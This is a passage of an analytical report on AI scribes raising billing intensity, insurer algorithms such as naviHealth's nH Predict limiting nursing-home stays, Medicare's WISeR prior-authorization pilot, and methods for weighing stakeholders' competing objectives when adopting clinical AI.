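Vendors' own case studies report larger gains. According to PHTI, one health system with several hospitals saw level 5 visits rise by 5% and level 4 visits by 7% after it adopted a scribe, which brought in an extra $1,004 per clinician per month. That is about $12,000 a year, four times the UCSF estimate. The number comes from a KLAS Research study of customers of the scribe company Suki, which hosts the study on its website. Axios' *Future of Health Care* describes the gain as "as much as" $1,000, which suggests that it was at the top of the range. *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework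 to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026) and *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) repeat the figure from the same case, so they don't independently confirm it.

Similar caution applies to the other results collected in *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025). Abridge reported an 11% rise in physician work RVUs at Riverside Health in Virginia. Microsoft, whose subsidiary Nuance makes DAX, reported with Northwestern Medicine that clinicians billed more high-level visits. At Texas Oncology, the average number of documented diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. A vendor is unlikely to publicize a customer whose revenue stayed flat, so these cases show what is possible but are weak evidence of what the average buyer gets.

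### What payers see

Payers mostly judge scribes by how much more they have to pay. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of scribes. The table shows the share of office visits that each system billed at level 4 or 5.

| Health system | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 |
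|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

Coding intensity rose in every system, but the study can't show how much of the rise came from scribes. It has no comparison group, and it starts in 2018, years before most of the adoption. The rules for choosing a visit's level also changed in 2021, to focus on the doctor's decisions or time rather than the patient's history and examination. In an earlier analysis, Trilliant Health found that level 4 visits by established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits to physicians' offices between 2018 and 2023, so the six systems were probably following a wider trend, at least in part. A better study would compare them with similar systems that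 adopted scribes later.

The most prominent dollar estimate concerns inpatient coding tools. In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of insurers, attributed $942 million of its members' spending from 2023 to 2025 to a sharp increase in patients with complex conditions on their records. The analysis covered inpatient stays (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). About 70% of the added cost came from secondary diagnoses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). One such diagnosis is anaemia after major bowel surgery, which software can detect from a single laboratory value.

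BCBSA found many more anaemia diagnoses without a matching rise in blood transfusions, and concluded that the patients were not sicker. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because doctors treat many anaemic patients without a transfusion, and hospitals may have started recording mild cases they used to leave out. The association named no hospitals or vendors and did not show that any particular diagnosis was wrong. Its head of data science, Luke Chalker, said several factors contribute to coding intensity. BCBSA's member insurers also pay these bills, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

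BCBSA's earlier research had a more specific weakness in how it selected hospitals. *BCBS study*, in Becker's Payer Issues, reports that the share of maternity patients diagnosed with anaemia from blood loss rose from about 4% to more than 12% at some hospitals between mid-2022 and early 2025. Those hospitals were the top 10% by growth in case complexity. Because the researchers selected them for fast growth in coding, they would show fast growth whatever the cause. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers would need to know when each hospital started using its AI software.

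That earlier study also estimated extra outpatient spending at $1.67 billion or more, alongside $663 million for inpatients, according to HFMA (2026), an association of health care finance managers. The outpatient figure is more relevant to scribes, but it covers AI-enabled coding in general, so it can't be used to estimate what scribes cost.

PHTI's evidence comes partly from a private workshop in January 2026, where insurers said coding intensity rose as soon as clinicians turned on their AI tools. Caroline Pearson, who runs PHTI, told STAT reporter Trang (2026) that investors, insurers and providers had all agreed in private that "scribes are increasing coding intensity." The claim is somewhat more credible because providers agreed with it even though it weakens their public argument, but their agreement doesn't show how large the increase is or whether the new codes are accurate.

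PHTI published a longer report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*, in October 2026. According to Pennic, PHTI warns that under fee-for-service payment, AI for administrative work is increasing billing and adding friction instead of lowering total spending. That reading of the incentives is reasonable, but the report's best-known figure is still the $1,004 from Suki's customer.

Forecasters have begun to include AI's effect on medical costs in their estimates. The consultancy PwC expects medical costs in employers' plans to rise by 9% from all causes in 2027 and lists AI documentation among the largest drivers, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, also expects AI to raise billing costs at first but save money in the long term, according to Hughes' *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz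 says* (2026).

### Fuller notes or inflated bills

The American Hospital Association (AHA) rejects the insurers' account. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that patients are older and sicker, that simpler care has moved out of hospitals, and that changes in coding rules have altered the figures. It adds that clinicians remain legally responsible for accurate codes. As evidence of sicker patients, AHA cites a 5% rise in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals calculate that index from the diagnoses and procedures they code, so it goes up if software finds more billable diagnoses, even when the patients are the same.

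AHA has a stronger case when it accuses insurers of inconsistency. Some of the companies that complain about hospitals' coding have told investors that their own members are sicker, and Medicare Advantage pays insurers more for sicker members.

Vendors and many clinicians argue that doctors used to under-code. Dai and colleagues explain that busy clinicians leave out long-standing conditions, understate how complex a decision was, or omit the detail that a code requires. Trilliant Health adds that some chose lower codes for fear of breaking the federal law against false claims. On this view, a scribe lets doctors bill for work they were already doing.

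This probably explains part of the increase. Trilliant Health also considers fraud unlikely because it would take a conspiracy across unrelated health systems or vendors. That argument is less convincing, because the vendors' customers all gain from higher codes, so several vendors could independently design products that favour them.

Payers can object even to accurate notes, because insurers and Medicare set their prices when many notes were incomplete. Complete notes therefore raise spending even if every new code is correct and the care is unchanged. Bot Mutiny reports that Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, thinks many of the newly captured diagnoses are legitimate but says some raise the payment without affecting the patient's care.

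Auditors could test the accuracy of codes directly by comparing recordings with signed notes and bills. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits of this kind, and Trilliant Health points out that scribes create the evidence for them. But the health systems that Olson and colleagues studied promised to erase the recordings after a short time, which protects patients' privacy. Auditors would therefore need to take their sample quickly or ask some patients for permission to keep the audio longer.

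### How payers respond

Some insurers have started "downcoding," which means paying for a visit at a lower level than the one the clinician billed. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically cut many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. Dai and colleagues report similar reviews at Aetna Better Health, which runs Medicaid plans. Other insurers compare a doctor's codes with those of peers who treat similar patients. (Insurers also use algorithms to limit or deny care, which raises different problems.)

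The AHA says these programmes often reduce payments without anyone reading the medical record, and that insurers often reverse the cuts on appeal. According to PHTI, several insurers have paused or withdrawn their policies after doctors and state regulators opposed them. In 2026, legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict downcoding by AI.

An insurer can also lower its fees for everyone, which would hurt practices that never bought a scribe. In an invented example, a level 3 visit pays $90 and a level 4 visit pays $130, and practices bill half their visits at each level, so the average visit brings in $110. Most practices then adopt scribes and bill 60% of visits at level 4, which raises their average to $114. If the insurer cuts all fees by 3.5% to return to its old spending, practices with scribes go back to $110 a visit, but those without fall to about $106.

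A practice now has a financial reason to buy a scribe whether or not its doctors are burned out. PHTI cites federal data suggesting that smaller, rural and independent providers are the least likely to have adopted predictive AI. PHTI suggests that payers consider adjusting prices for level 4 and 5 visits at practices whose coding intensity suddenly increases. This would spare practices whose coding hasn't changed, but it could also penalize one that had just begun to treat sicker patients.

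### What patients notice and what they don't

A patient may pay more for the same visit. At the invented prices above, moving a visit from level 3 to level 4 adds $40 to the fee. A patient who owes 20% of the fee pays $8 more, one who hasn't met their deductible pays the full $40, and one with a flat copayment pays nothing extra that day. If insurers' costs rise overall, premiums are likely to rise too.

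Mistakes in a note can do more serious harm. Scribes sometimes invent details or leave out things the patient said. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports that such errors are hard to detect and could lead to medical mistakes and lawsuits. A wrong diagnosis can also stay in the record and mislead the next doctor. Clinicians can catch errors by reading the draft carefully, but this takes up some of the time the scribe was supposed to save. A hospital that rewards finishing notes quickly could make its scribe less safe.

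Consent also takes more than a yes or no at the start of a visit. Some patients may find it awkward to refuse a doctor whose help they need. Dai and colleagues suggest telling patients that an AI assistant records the visit to help with the note, and that the clinician reviews and controls the result. That explanation is clear, but it doesn't mention that a fuller note may raise the bill, so a patient who agrees to the recording hasn't necessarily agreed to its use in billing.

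For patients, the main appeal of an AI scribe is a doctor who looks at them instead of a screen. Clinicians in Olson and colleagues' study rated their ability to give undivided attention at 6.5 out of 10 before the scribe and 8.6 with it. The researchers did not ask patients whether they noticed a difference, and clinicians also rated whether patients could understand their notes. Abridge and Microsoft claim better patient experiences at Riverside and Northwestern, but both companies were promoting their own products.

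Saved time can go to extra appointments instead. The multisite study that found 13.4 fewer minutes in the record per eight scheduled hours also found about half an extra visit a week. A doctor with 40 scheduled hours would save roughly 67 minutes a week, and half a visit might take 10 or 15 of them. So far this doesn't look like the "vicious cycle" that participants in Houston feared, in which a hospital buys AI and then needs more patients to pay for it. Some clinicians in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* said that scribes hadn't helped them see more patients. But these results mostly describe doctors who were free to decide how to use the saved time, and a hospital under financial pressure could make that decision for them.

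Holmgren and colleagues tracked visits, billing and denials, while Trilliant Health and BCBSA used insurance claims. None of these data show whether a patient's note was correct or whether the patient felt heard. A hospital could learn something about both at modest cost by checking a random sample of notes against the audio before staff erase it, and by asking the same patients about the visit and what they paid.

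### Whether the purpose of scribes has changed

Dai and colleagues argue that companies have changed how they sell scribes. Their main evidence is a July 2025 funding announcement in which Ambience Healthcare said its product "drives revenue-cycle performance." They call this a clear pivot from earlier messages about saving doctors' time. But a company raising money has good reason to emphasize revenue, and one announcement doesn't show what hospitals wanted from the product or what Ambience had told them before.

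In early 2025, health systems were already adopting scribes to reduce burnout and improve labour productivity, according to PHTI's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *Early evaluation of AI scribes finds decreased burnout but limited financial ROI* reports that PHTI found less burnout but no proven financial return at that time, and that the industry had no standard metrics for judging scribes. By April 2026, Trang reports, health systems were praising scribes for reducing burnout and for increasing payments from insurers they believed had been underpaying them.

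The financial case does seem to have changed from getting more work out of each doctor to getting more revenue out of each visit. To establish a metric shift, though, we would need to see the same organization change how it judged its scribe. The evidence from named health systems looks like this:

| Health system | Evidence from the introduction of a scribe | Evidence about later results |
|---|---|---|
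| Stanford Health Care | An early study measured usability, workload and burnout | No comparable account of renewal |
| University of Michigan Health-West | An early study examined burnout and the burden of documentation | No comparable account of renewal |
| UCSF | Voluntary use from August 2023, with no demand for more visits | Researchers reported RVUs, visits and denials in 2026 |
| Riverside Health | No separate statement of aims | Abridge reported on burnout, RVUs and patient experience together |
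| Northwestern Medicine | No separate statement of aims | A report with Microsoft covered access, well-being, patient experience and financial return |

The Stanford and Michigan evidence comes from *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals*, a review of published research. None of the five cases includes both a hospital's criteria at launch and its criteria for renewal, so there is too little evidence to tell whether metrics for scribes shifted toward revenue. The hospitals' contracts and committee minutes might show whether they did.

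UCSF comes closest to a before-and-after account, but its researchers were studying the financial effects of scribes, not deciding whether to renew them. UCSF also convened a panel to choose metrics for scribes, and studying revenue doesn't mean anyone stopped caring about burnout.

Even a clear shift toward measuring revenue would have an innocent explanation. A survey can detect a change in burnout after 30 days, but a billing study needs months of claims, so financial results would tend to appear later regardless of who held power. RVU data are also easier to collect than responses to another survey of busy clinicians.

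Comparing practices with different payment contracts could separate these explanations. A practice paid per visit gains directly from billing higher codes, while one paid a fixed sum per patient, with no adjustment for recorded diagnoses, does not. Both have access to RVUs and have to wait for claims data. If only the practices paid per visit made RVUs a condition of renewing their scribes, neither convenience nor the delay in claims data would explain the difference.

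## Insurers' algorithms: when the payer sets the target

Hospitals and doctors choose AI scribes, and payers can only react to the bills. But when a patient needs care after leaving hospital, a payer may control both the prediction of how long that care will last and the target its staff must meet. The best-documented case is nH Predict, a tool from the company naviHealth that estimates how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing home. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020.

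Much of the evidence comes from four articles that Casey Ross and Bob Herman published in the health news outlet STAT in 2023, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. Ross and Herman obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees, most of whom remained anonymous.

### How an insurer decides when to stop paying

After a stroke, a fall or major surgery, many older people need skilled nursing or rehabilitation before they can manage at home. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility after a three-day hospital stay. Medicare Advantage insurers must cover the same basic care but usually require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a service in advance. Once the patient is in the facility, the insurer keeps reviewing whether to continue paying.

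In 2022, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, while 30 days of nursing and therapy visits at home cost about $1,907, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). Medicare Advantage insurers negotiate their own prices, but they usually save money when a patient goes home sooner.

Several insurers, including UnitedHealthcare and Humana, paid naviHealth to manage this care. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, entered the patient's diagnoses, age and living situation, and answered questions such as how much help the patient needed to get to the toilet. The software found similar patients in a database of six million and estimated the length of stay and a discharge date. The case manager then followed the patient's progress and either asked for more time or recommended that payment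 stop. A physician reviewer made the final decision.

The model was trained to predict how long earlier patients had stayed, which is a poor proxy for how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the care management algorithm, told STAT that "length of stay is not some biological variable." Some people leave because their insurance stops paying, and training a model on their records shortens its estimates. The estimate is also an average, so it will be too short for many patients even if it is right overall.

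Checking predicted dates against actual ones wouldn't reveal either problem, because the prediction is partly self-fulfilling: many patients leave when payment stops.

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, entered a Wisconsin nursing home in 2019 with a predicted stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth customer, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still couldn't dress or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found she was owed more than three weeks of treatment.

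### From 3% to 1%

In November 2023 STAT reported that naviHealth had told its case managers to keep nursing home stays in 2022 within 3% of the length nH Predict projected. For 2023 the target was less than 1%. The 2023 target appeared in a list of a case manager's performance goals and in a presentation to a larger group that tracked results by month. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, also remembered the target falling from 3% to 1%. The company fired her in the spring of 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing paperwork late.

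The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. If the software projected 10 days for each of ten patients, they could stay 101 days in total. If one caught pneumonia and needed an extra 10 days, the other nine would have to leave a day early, on average, for the case manager to meet the goal.

A naviHealth spokesperson did not dispute that the 1% target existed, but said it was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. According to the spokesperson, supervisors looked into the reasons when a case manager missed the target, but did not apply it to an individual patient's care. UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors made those decisions using Medicare's criteria.

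It is less clear how much harder the target became. The 2023 document included "short stays," in which a patient soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, while the 2022 document didn't mention them. Suppose one of the ten patients above goes back to hospital after two days. If the company leaves that patient out, the other nine can stay a total of 92.7 days under a 3% margin. If it counts that patient, they can stay 99 days under a 1% margin. So if naviHealth counted short stays only from 2023, the 1% target could have been easier to meet than the 3% one. But if it also counted them in 2022, the target did get harder to meet, and former case managers did describe targets that kept getting narrower.

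This is still the most direct evidence of a metric shift in the cases considered so far. Within a year, a company owned by an insurer changed the standard for its staff, apparently in the direction that saved the insurer money. The usual innocent explanations don't fit well. The ease of counting length of stay doesn't explain a narrower margin, and regulators were pushing the other way. The company might have learned that patients did just as well when they left on the predicted date, but the measures STAT listed from the presentation covered stays, caseloads and how often staff met patients in person, not how patients fared at home.

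Former employees said naviHealth's prediction was a guide before UnitedHealth's Optum division bought the company and a target afterwards, but this is weaker evidence about power than it seems. naviHealth had offered insurers a share of the savings from the start, and Walter lost her coverage almost a year before the sale. Optum also took on many more clinical staff and wanted to standardize their training, during a pandemic that disrupted nursing homes everywhere.

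Senate staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, but cited STAT for the employee targets. The public evidence that the target changed from 3% to 1% therefore still comes from STAT's documents and interviews.

### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Documents from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth might show how naviHealth counted short stays in 2022. The families of two members who had died sued the company in Minnesota in November 2023, accusing it of using nH Predict to deny care in violation of its insurance agreements. A federal judge let some of the claims go ahead in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted six of the families' seven requests at least in part and ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, as Becker's reported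 in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

Optum has said the lawsuit has no merit. By August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the families' *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). In May the court had reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can cover other members, so a finding about how nH Predict affected patients' care probably won't come soon.

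### What the Senate found about denials

The subcommittee's Democratic staff obtained figures that insurers don't have to publish. The table shows what share of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility each company initially denied.

| Insurer | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

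UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose ninefold, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for it. But the rate had begun to rise before then. Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017 and denied a smaller share in 2022 than in 2019, so naviHealth's involvement can't be the whole explanation. The denials were also refusals to admit patients, whereas the 1% target concerned how long patients stayed. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make admission decisions.

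Across all types of care, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose only slightly, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022. A regulator who monitored only that figure, the one insurers report, would have missed the change in nursing home care.

The companies' own documents show that savings influenced their decisions about software. CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests the company thought it should deny. CVS also put off a plan to require fewer authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward." A wrong approval costs an insurer the price of the stay, but the patient bears most of the harm from a wrong denial. An insurer that considers only its own costs will therefore set the threshold for approval too high.

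UnitedHealthcare's documents are more ambiguous. In 2021 a committee learned that a model for sorting requests had made reviews faster and increased denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence the original reviewers had missed. If so, some of those denials corrected earlier mistakes.

### Why appeals can't give the error rate

In 2022 Medicare Advantage insurers received more than 46 million authorization requests and denied about 3.4 million of them in whole or part. Patients appealed fewer than 10% of the denials, and insurers reversed the vast majority of those. It is tempting to conclude that most denials are wrong, but the people who appeal may have unusually strong cases. The error rate for all denials is

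error rate = a × w + (1 − a) × u

where a is the share of denials that people appeal, w is the share of appealed denials that were wrong, and u is the share of the others that were wrong. Suppose patients appeal 10% of denials, 80% of the appeals succeed, and every appeal reaches the right answer. If all the other denials were correct, the overall error rate would be 8%. If they were all wrong, it would be 98%. The appeals alone can't narrow that range.

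The inspector general of the US health department examined a random sample of denials from 2019 and found that 13% of the denied authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure covers many kinds of care. The rate for nursing homes may be higher, because care after a hospital stay was among the areas most prone to wrongful denials.

Appeals don't always produce the right answer either. An insurer may reverse a reasonable denial because the doctor later sent missing records, and patients with good cases can lose. Dolores Millam, who had a broken leg, lost her first two appeals after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her nursing home. A judge later ordered full payment of the bill, which had reached almost $40,000.

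Insurers can also reduce appeals without making better decisions. Lynch said a supervisor told her that too many of her patients appealed. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed. The group's stated aim was to make the right decision earlier, which would help those patients. But if the company took extra care only with people likely to appeal, its overturn rate would fall while wrongful denials continued for other patients.

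### The case for shorter stays

Insurers had good reasons to question how long people stayed in nursing homes. For decades many homes kept patients as long as Medicare would pay, and some billed for care that patients didn't need or never received. Tom Scully, a former head of Medicare who founded naviHealth, complained that many patients stayed 20 days simply because the rules allowed it. Under traditional Medicare, patients start paying part of the cost after day 20, so the decision to end a stay then may depend more on money than on recovery. A prediction based on similar patients can help identify such stays.

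Most people would also rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. The subcommittee's staff acknowledge studies in which Medicare Advantage members used less care after leaving the hospital and did as well as other patients or better. Those studies mostly used data from 2018 or earlier, before the targets for employees that STAT described. Several former naviHealth employees thought the algorithm was useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

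Premiums matter to patients too. Medicare Advantage plans attract members with lower premiums and extras such as dental care, and denying needless care helps pay for both. A healthy 67-year-old might sensibly accept stricter limits on nursing home care in return for a cheaper plan. Insurers can also argue that they need some check on providers, particularly if hospitals' AI is raising bills.

But that person would need to know about the limits, and the insurer would have to pass on the savings. In a 2022 paper, Optum executives reported that naviHealth saved more than 20% on each episode of care, but that figure doesn't show how much of the savings reached members. Taxpayers haven't obviously gained either. The subcommittee cites an estimate that the government spent 22% more on Medicare Advantage in 2024 than traditional Medicare would have cost for the same people.

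### Rules that require individual review

US law already limited the use of averages to deny care. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a federal judge ruled that Medicare's contractors had to assess each nursing home patient's need for daily physical therapy individually and could not rely on unauthorized blanket rules.

Since January 2024, federal regulations have barred Medicare Advantage insurers from using their own coverage criteria where Medicare's are fully established. CMS says insurers may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay but can't end payment based on that prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. States have also acted. California, for example, has required since January 2025 that a physician or other qualified clinician make any denial based on medical necessity. But federal law largely stops states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage,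 so state laws mainly protect people with other private insurance.

Requiring a clinician to make the decision may change little if a target has already influenced the case the clinician sees. UnitedHealth says physicians already made all its denials, but a case manager under pressure to meet the 1% target could choose not to ask for more time. The Senate staff recommended that insurers' internal committees write rules to keep predictions from unduly influencing reviewers. An auditor would find such influence hard to detect without also seeing how managers judge their staff.

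Scrutiny may have had some effect. In November 2023, two months before federal audits were due to start, naviHealth dropped rules that prevented its frontline reviewers from approving rehabilitation for most permanent nursing home residents. The company attributed the change to a routine internal review. There seems to be no public record of whether it kept the 1% target.

### WISeR: paying contractors from the savings

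In January 2026 the government brought a similar approach to traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorization. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. One contractor in each state, usually a technology company, reviews requests and may use AI. Doctors can skip the request, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

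CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that a contractor earns a share of the money Medicare saves when it turns down a request that doesn't meet the coverage rules. It earns nothing for an approval. CMS has added several safeguards:

- A licensed clinician must review every denial.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the contractor's expense.
- The contractor loses its payment if a resubmission or appeal overturns the denial.
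- CMS audits decisions and cuts the contractor's pay if they are inaccurate or late.

The last of these matters most, because many wrongful denials may go unchallenged. In an invented example, a contractor earns $100 for each denial and makes 1,000 correct ones, for $100,000. It also makes 100 wrongful denials, of which doctors and patients successfully appeal 10. The other 90 bring in $9,000. CMS would have to cut the contractor's total pay by more than about 8% to make the wrongful denials unprofitable. A smaller penalty, or an audit that missed most of the errors, would leave the contractor better off.

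The quality measures also seem narrower than those CMS first described. When it announced the pilot in June 2025, CMS said payment would also depend on whether contractors improved the experience of patients and providers. The payment document lists accuracy and timeliness, and other measures may be added later. That could be a metric shift, or CMS may have started with what it could measure soonest.

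The first study, led by Hannah Neprash, compared the six states with the rest of the country and found a quick drop in use, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and other targeted services by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, which suggests the pilot caused the drop. The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, perhaps because doctors had learned how to get requests approved.

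Neprash and colleagues could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only have been delayed. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that in February CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were still awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days, when the limit was three. CMS sent warnings to four of the six contractors in the first three months, and it questioned the pattern of denials at one of them. Two replied that the problems came from a rushed or technically difficult start. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. If CMS judged the pilot only by the fall in use, it would count some of those delays as savings.

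The pilot is planned to run until 2031 but may end sooner. GAO concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. The Senate declined in July to take up a repeal, but a House committee had already approved a ban on funding the pilot. The temporary law that funds the government, including the pilot, expires on 11 December 2026.

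## Combining conflicting objectives

An insurer that controls both a prediction and its employees' targets can define success largely by itself. A hospital usually needs more cooperation, because clinicians can ignore a tool, payers can dispute the bills it helps to write, and some patients can go elsewhere. When these groups want different things, someone has to combine their objectives into one decision. The choice of method can determine that decision, even if each group's objectives stay the same.

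Suppose a hospital is choosing between two versions of an AI scribe. Option A drafts the note and suggests billing codes, while option B only drafts the note. Each group scores both options from 0 to 10. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

| | Clinicians | Administrators | Patients | Payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 8 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Option B | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Clinicians slightly prefer A because it saves them some coding work, and administrators like the extra revenue. Patients and payers expect higher bills.

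### One weighted score

The hospital could give each group a weight, multiply each score by its group's weight and add up the results. With equal weights of 0.25, B wins by 6.5 to 6.0. If clinicians get 0.3, administrators 0.5, and patients and payers 0.1 each, A wins by 7.6 to 6.4:

A: (0.3 × 8) + (0.5 × 9) + (0.1 × 4) + (0.1 × 3) = 7.6

B: (0.3 × 7) + (0.5 × 6) + (0.1 × 7) + (0.1 × 6) = 6.4

Whoever sets the weights can therefore pick the winner while appearing to follow a formula. If the other three groups share the remaining weight equally, A wins once administrators have more than about 36% of the total. Agreeing on the weights before anyone submits scores makes this harder, but people can often guess what scores each group will give.

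The groups can also exaggerate. With equal weights, administrators could lower their score for B from 6 to 3, and A would win by 6.0 to 5.75. Patients could respond by giving A a zero, which would put B ahead again. After a few rounds of this, the scores would be a poor measure of what anyone thinks.

Even honest scores may not be comparable. A clinician's one-point preference for A might reflect a few minutes saved, while a patient's three-point preference for B might reflect a bill they can't pay. Measuring outcomes in minutes and dollars would help, but someone would still have to decide how many dollars a minute is worth, much like setting the cost ratio for an alert. Because the groups' interests overlap, adding their scores can also count one harm twice, as when payers and patients both score A low because it will raise premiums.

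### Minimum standards and vetoes

In a weighted total, a large gain for one group can offset a loss for another. A minimum standard prevents this. If an option needs a score of at least 5 from every group, option A fails whatever the weights, because patients gave it 4 and payers gave it 3. If several options pass, the hospital needs another rule to choose among them.

People can exaggerate their scores under minimum standards too. Administrators could score B at 4 and leave the hospital with no acceptable option. A standard that other people can check, such as a limit on how many signed notes may list a wrong medicine, is harder to manipulate. But someone has to choose the limit, and a lenient limit would not rule out any of the options.

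One reasonable minimum is whatever each group would have without the new system. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) uses this idea in a mathematical model of regions that share donated organs. Sharing wastes fewer organs, but a policy that treats all patients equally across regions can take so many organs from regions with plenty of donors that they end up worse off. Okada's procedure searches for the policy that does the most good overall while leaving each region no worse off, to a close approximation, than it would be alone. A region that loses by sharing has a reason to withdraw, just as nurses who are worse off because of an alert have a reason to stop answering it. But this minimum also protects advantages that a group should never have had.

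When each group has a veto, any one of them can block an option without showing that it falls below any standard. This may suit grave risks, such as when a patient safety officer considers a tool dangerous. But payers could also veto option A until the hospital offered them a discount. If every group can veto any change, a bad tool already in use will be hard to remove.

*A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2025) describes a system that falls between a minimum standard and a veto. The team developed it for Advocate Health, a large health system in the US Southeast and Midwest, using published guidance, interviews with staff and patients, and a design workshop. They decided against a weighted risk score because the necessary data rarely exist and a total can hide one serious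 risk among several small ones.

Reviewers instead answer questions such as whether the tool sends billing information to a third party without a human checking it. One high-risk answer in the detailed review makes the whole tool high risk and sends it to a governance committee, which can approve it, limit it to a pilot or study, or refuse it. About half of the tools reviewed so far have passed a shorter initial screen as low risk.

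The leader who wants the tool is best placed to influence this process. They supply much of the evidence and help the data scientists decide whether possible harms are minor. After launch, the same leader regularly confirms that the tool is delivering the expected benefits. An optimistic leader could keep a tool away from the committee without breaking any rules, unless the data scientists object.

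### Scorecards left uncombined

A hospital can also present each group's results separately and let decision-makers weigh them. Option A's four scores show which groups object, which its average of 6.0 hides. Staff can then ask those groups why. If patients and payers mainly fear inflated bills, the hospital might keep the suggested codes but have a professional coder check each one. Suppose the revised option scores 7, 8, 7 and 6. Administrators would prefer it to B and the other groups would like it as much as B, so the hospital could choose it over B without anyone having to agree on weights.

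*Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes how researchers cut the time needed to simulate a year of kidney transplants from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. They ran 50,000 simulations, built a website where committee members could explore the results, and highlighted four policies that balanced the objectives differently. Choosing between policies by their simulated results is probably easier than arguing about whether a criterion deserves a weight of 10% or 15%.

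Someone still has to make the choice, and this method gives that person a lot of discretion. The bank supervisors who ignored parts of their balanced scorecard had the same freedom. Analysts also have influence, because they decide which outcomes to simulate and which policies to highlight.

### A consensus panel at UCSF

In a Delphi process, panel members rate proposals separately over several rounds, and organizers use the ratings to find where the members agree. *Consensus on Recommended Functions of a Smart Home System* explains that anonymity and repeated rounds reduce peer pressure and keep one person from dominating. But organizers still choose the panel and the cutoffs. In some modified versions they also write the first list of proposals, as the researcher did for *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings*, so an idea left off the list may never be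 rated.

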